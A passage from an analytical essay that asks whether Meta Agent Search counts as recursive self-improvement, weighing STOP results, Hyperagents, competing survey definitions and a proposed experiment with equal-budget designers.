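The budget has to be equal because a designer that makes more model calls or tests more candidates can find better agents without being better at design. The fourth test distinguishes recursion from a single upgrade. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026), which describes agents that rewrite their own skills, similarly distinguishes an agent's task performance from its "meta-productivity", the rate at which a line of agents produces stronger descendants.

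A system could pass all four and still not produce Good's explosion. Suppose the first change to the designer raises Q by 10 points and each later change adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never exceeds 20 points, however many times the process repeats. Progress accelerates only if the gains grow from round to round.

The tests are hard to pass, but STOP shows that it is possible. Zelikman and colleagues let an improver rewrite itself for four rounds while it worked on learning parity with noise, a problem in which the solver has to work out a hidden odd-or-even rule from examples, some of them mislabelled. They then ran the resulting improver, without further changes, on five other problems. The table gives average scores in per cent.

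| Problem | Starting solution | After the original improver | After the self-improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| 3-SAT (logic formulas) | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Max-cut (dividing a network) | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

The self-improved version won on all five new problems, which is good evidence for the second test and fair evidence for the third. However, the two versions may have used different amounts of their budgets, because the original improver asks for one batch of candidates and stops, while the new one keeps trying as long as it has calls left and still makes progress. On the noisy parity problem, the researchers also ran a simple improver that repeated until it had used its whole budget, but they report no such comparison on the five new problems.

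For the fourth test, average performance on the noisy parity problem rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model. Individual runs with GPT-4 did not always improve. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a program that is better at improving other solutions is not necessarily better at improving itself.

### How Meta Agent Search scores

| Test | Result | Evidence |
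|---|---|---|
| Products improve | Sometimes | Clear gains on DROP and MGSM with GPT-3.5, but mostly losses to self-consistency in the 2026 re-evaluation |
| An improvement reaches the designer | Only as text | New agents and scores enter GPT-4o's prompt, but its instructions, loop and weights stay the same |
| The changed designer does better at equal budget | Not shown, with some evidence against | GPT-4o did no better with the full archive than without its own earlier agents |
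| This repeats | Not shown | No experiment has established a first improvement in the designer |

The third row matters most. It is based on El and colleagues' comparison, in which the full archive clearly hurt performance on MGSM. The budgets were not quite equal, but the difference favoured the full archive, because searches that used it had longer prompts and so processed more text.

### The case for counting it

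The best argument in favour is that GPT-4o and its archive form one designer, which changes every time an agent enters the archive. The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives this view some support. It defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which a system modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the updated system for later tasks and further modifications. Its formal description of a system includes memory as well as models and code, and its examples include A-MEM, a system that updates its own notes.

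An archive is a kind of memory, so Meta Agent Search meets this definition if adding an agent to the archive counts as a system modifying its own memory. The definition doesn't require the change to improve the system. The survey describes a system getting better at improving itself as a "possibility" that makes the approach appealing. A system could therefore qualify after passing only the second test.

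Frozen weights also don't rule out learning. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes in-context reinforcement learning, in which a program calls the same model repeatedly and adds each attempt and its reward to the prompt. On tasks such as the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, the model's answers improve as this history grows. Meta Agent Search's archive has much the same form, with programs as the attempts and validation scores as the rewards.

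That makes learning from the archive plausible, but the third test is whether it happened. Meta Agent Search is a harder setting than an arithmetic puzzle because each attempt is a whole program and each reward is a noisy score. El and colleagues found no benefit from the full archive, although Lee and colleagues' more capable designer made good use of its history. The argument may therefore hold for some later systems based on Meta Agent Search, but the evidence doesn't support it for the original.

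A second, simpler argument is that one AI system is designing better AI systems, which is what Good described. Lu and colleagues treat their Meta-Agent Challenge as a "proxy" for recursive self-improvement because it connects building agents and evaluating them in a closed loop. They also list Meta Agent Search among earlier work on meta agents.

Building an agent is a necessary step in recursive self-improvement, so it makes sense to test it. But in Good's argument, the better machine then becomes the designer. In both the Meta-Agent Challenge and Meta Agent Search, the new agent is used to answer questions while the original designer continues to design agents.

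The discovered agents were also not clearly better than GPT-4o, the model that designed them. On ARC, the best discovered agent on GPT-3.5 scored below GPT-4o with plain chain-of-thought, though another discovered agent roughly doubled GPT-4o's score when GPT-4o ran it. If that agent had also made GPT-4o better at writing agents, using it in the search loop to write new agents would have been a real step towards recursion, but the loop has no way to do this.

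### The case against

The most common objection to calling this recursive self-improvement is that the meta agent's code and weights never change. Fixed weights alone don't rule it out, because the weights also stay fixed in DGM-Hyperagents, whose meta agents did become better at improving other agents. Fixed code is a more serious limit because GPT-4o cannot add a step, a tool or a new kind of record to its own procedure. But a designer could still improve without a code change by reading something useful.

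The agents that Meta Agent Search discovers do not design other agents, but the further objection that they cannot design anything goes beyond the evidence. They only answer questions because of how people connected the parts of the system. An answer is text, which could be the code of an agent, so a discovered agent could at least attempt the design job if someone gave it the meta agent's prompt as its task.

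The third objection, that the full archive did not help, is the most damaging because it applies even if the archive counts as part of the designer. That is the best argument in favour, and it requires the designer to do better work with more of the archive. This objection is also the one that new evidence could most easily overturn. If repeated searches with a newer model showed that the archive improved the designer, and kept improving it as it grew, the fixed code would matter much less.

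On present evidence, Meta Agent Search is an automatic search with a memory. It improves the agents it produces, at least sometimes, and passes information back to the designer, but nobody has shown that this makes the designer better.

### What the original researchers say

Hu and colleagues place their paper among work on self-improving AI, but they don't claim that Meta Agent Search improves itself recursively or that the meta agent gets better. In their discussion of safety, they write that "self-improving AI systems" are becoming prominent and that their continued development "appears inevitable". They hope that publishing the work will encourage research into safe versions of it, so that progress in self-improving AI leads to systems aligned with human values.

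They use the term broadly. Their examples include STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning, and DiscoPOP, in which a foundation model writes formulas for training language models on human preferences. In DiscoPOP, as in Meta Agent Search, a model designs a component of other AI systems.

"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" proposes the recursive step only as future work. In its "higher-order ADAS", the search would also improve the meta agent, making the process "self-referential". The paper extends the idea to a "meta-meta agent" and cites the Gödel machine and STOP as earlier work in this direction.

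There are two ways to build it. One is to stack a second search on top of the first, so that a meta-meta agent writes meta agents. Scoring a single meta agent would take a whole search. A search cost about $300 in 2024, so trying 30 meta agents once each would have cost about $9,000, and a third level with another 30 candidates would have cost about $270,000. One search cost $5.61 in the 2025 re-run with Gemini, which would reduce those totals to about $170 and $5,000. Cost is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to the second level, although each meta agent would need several searches because results vary so much from run to run.

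*Hyperagents* makes the more basic objection that stacking leads to an "infinite regress", because the top level stays fixed however many levels people add. The alternative is to let one program both design agents and redesign itself, as STOP and DGM-Hyperagents do. Even for these systems, the researchers say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### How later writers draw the line

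*Hyperagents*, a paper co-written by Jeff Clune, one of the original three researchers, gives the clearest answer. It labels the version that replicates Meta Agent Search's approach "w/o self-improve", meaning without self-improvement. Its review of earlier work also cites Meta Agent Search under open-ended learning, separately from self-improving AI. But its abstract uses "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, saying that existing approaches to it "typically rely on fixed, handcrafted meta-level mechanisms".

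Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November, are more consistent. They use the word "Improver" for whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes, and write each step as

X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k)),

where X is the thing that changes, I is the Improver and Φ is the feedback. Recursive self-improvement has to extend to I. They warn that a system can keep producing better agents with a fixed update strategy, and that such gains do not establish a greater ability to produce further ones. Meta Agent Search fits that warning closely.

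*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) instead distinguishes "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has "no fixed external anchor". People choose the questions and the scoring rule in Meta Agent Search, so it counts as bounded self-refinement. But this definition is so strict that, read literally, it would also exclude a Gödel machine, which judges every rewrite against a utility function that people supply.

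At the other extreme, *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* allows "recursive self-improvement" to cover any iterative process in which a system improves its own future performance. It uses the narrower term "recursive self-design" for systems that change the mechanisms behind their own future behaviour and build later rounds on the versions they keep. The paper names the Darwin Gödel Machine as the closest match.

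The table applies each definition to Meta Agent Search. The entry for *Hyperagents* is its researchers' own label.

| Source | What has to happen | Does Meta Agent Search qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| *Hyperagents* | The meta agent can change itself | No |
| Liu and colleagues | The Improver gets better at producing improvements | Not on present evidence |
| *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* | The criteria or machinery of improvement change, with no fixed anchor | No |
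| Zhou and colleagues (the survey) | The system changes itself, keeps the change and uses it for further changes | Yes, if the archive is the designer's memory |
| *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* | The system improves its own future performance over repeated rounds | Yes, if "the system" includes the agents it builds |

The disagreement is mostly about whether the term describes how a process is structured or what it achieves. The broader definitions require only a loop in which outputs return as inputs. The narrower ones also require the designer to change, and Liu and colleagues require that the change make it more capable. The narrower use is more informative because it identifies the property that could let each improvement help produce the next. The broader use would nearly cover a programmer who keeps a list of past attempts and their scores.

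van Duijn and colleagues avoid much of the dispute by describing the structure. In their account of meta agents, an inner loop does the task and an outer loop improves the program that runs the inner one. Meta Agent Search has this two-level form. They discuss self-modifying agents in a separate section, although the boundary isn't strict. Their section on meta agents includes a coding agent that edits itself, which raised its score on software engineering tasks from 17% to 53%.

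### The missing experiment

The most direct way to settle the question is to give a discovered design the meta agent's job and see whether it produces better agents than the original meta agent. No published study appears to have done this. STOP and DGM-Hyperagents come closest, since both compared an evolved designer with its starting version on new tasks, but neither used an agent that Meta Agent Search discovered.

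The Multi-Step Peer Review Agent, which GPT-4o wrote for science questions, would be a good candidate. It would receive the meta agent's usual prompt and return the code of a forward function. Its four experts would each draft an agent, criticise the other three drafts and revise their own, and a final call would choose or combine the results. The expert titles would need to change from scientific fields to kinds of agent design. Researchers should make that change before seeing any results and adapt the hand-written designs in the same way.

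This designer would make 21 model calls for each new agent, compared with three for the original meta agent, leaving out repairs. It could win just because it makes more calls, so the comparison needs at least four designers:

| Designer | Calls per new agent | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Original meta agent | 3 | The starting point |
| Original meta agent, writing seven drafts and choosing one | 22 | Extra computation |
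| A hand-written design, such as LLM Debate, with more rounds | About 21 | Patterns that people already knew |
| Discovered Peer Review design | 21 | The design being tested |

All four would use the same designer model, executor model, starting archive and number of tested agents. The Peer Review design would have to beat the third designer as well as the first two, because otherwise the gain might come from a pattern that people had put into the starting archive.

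The experiment would need many searches, because the result of a single one depends so much on luck. Suppose the final scores of searches with the same designer have a standard deviation of five points, about what El and colleagues saw with the full archive on MGSM. To detect a true difference of five points between two designers in four experiments out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

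2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5² ÷ 5² ≈ 16 searches per designer.

For four designers that makes 64 searches, or about $19,000 at the 2024 price and $360 at the 2025 one.

If the discovered design won, Meta Agent Search would have improved its own designer, and it would pass the second and third tests once that design was serving as the designer. For the fourth test, the new designer would run its own search, and the best agent from that search would replace it. If performance improved in the first round but not in the second, the search would have found one better designer but no further improvement.

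A loss would be harder to interpret. GPT-4o wrote the Peer Review design to answer science questions, and the search never scored it on its ability to write agents. A fairer trial of the higher-order proposal would select designers for that ability from the start. Zelikman and colleagues did this in STOP, where an improver's score is the average quality of the solutions it produces:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks,

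where s is a starting solution and u measures its quality. In a higher-order Meta Agent Search, s would be a starting agent and u its accuracy on the validation questions. The search would then keep a new designer because of the agents it had made, even if that designer was no better at answering science questions itself.
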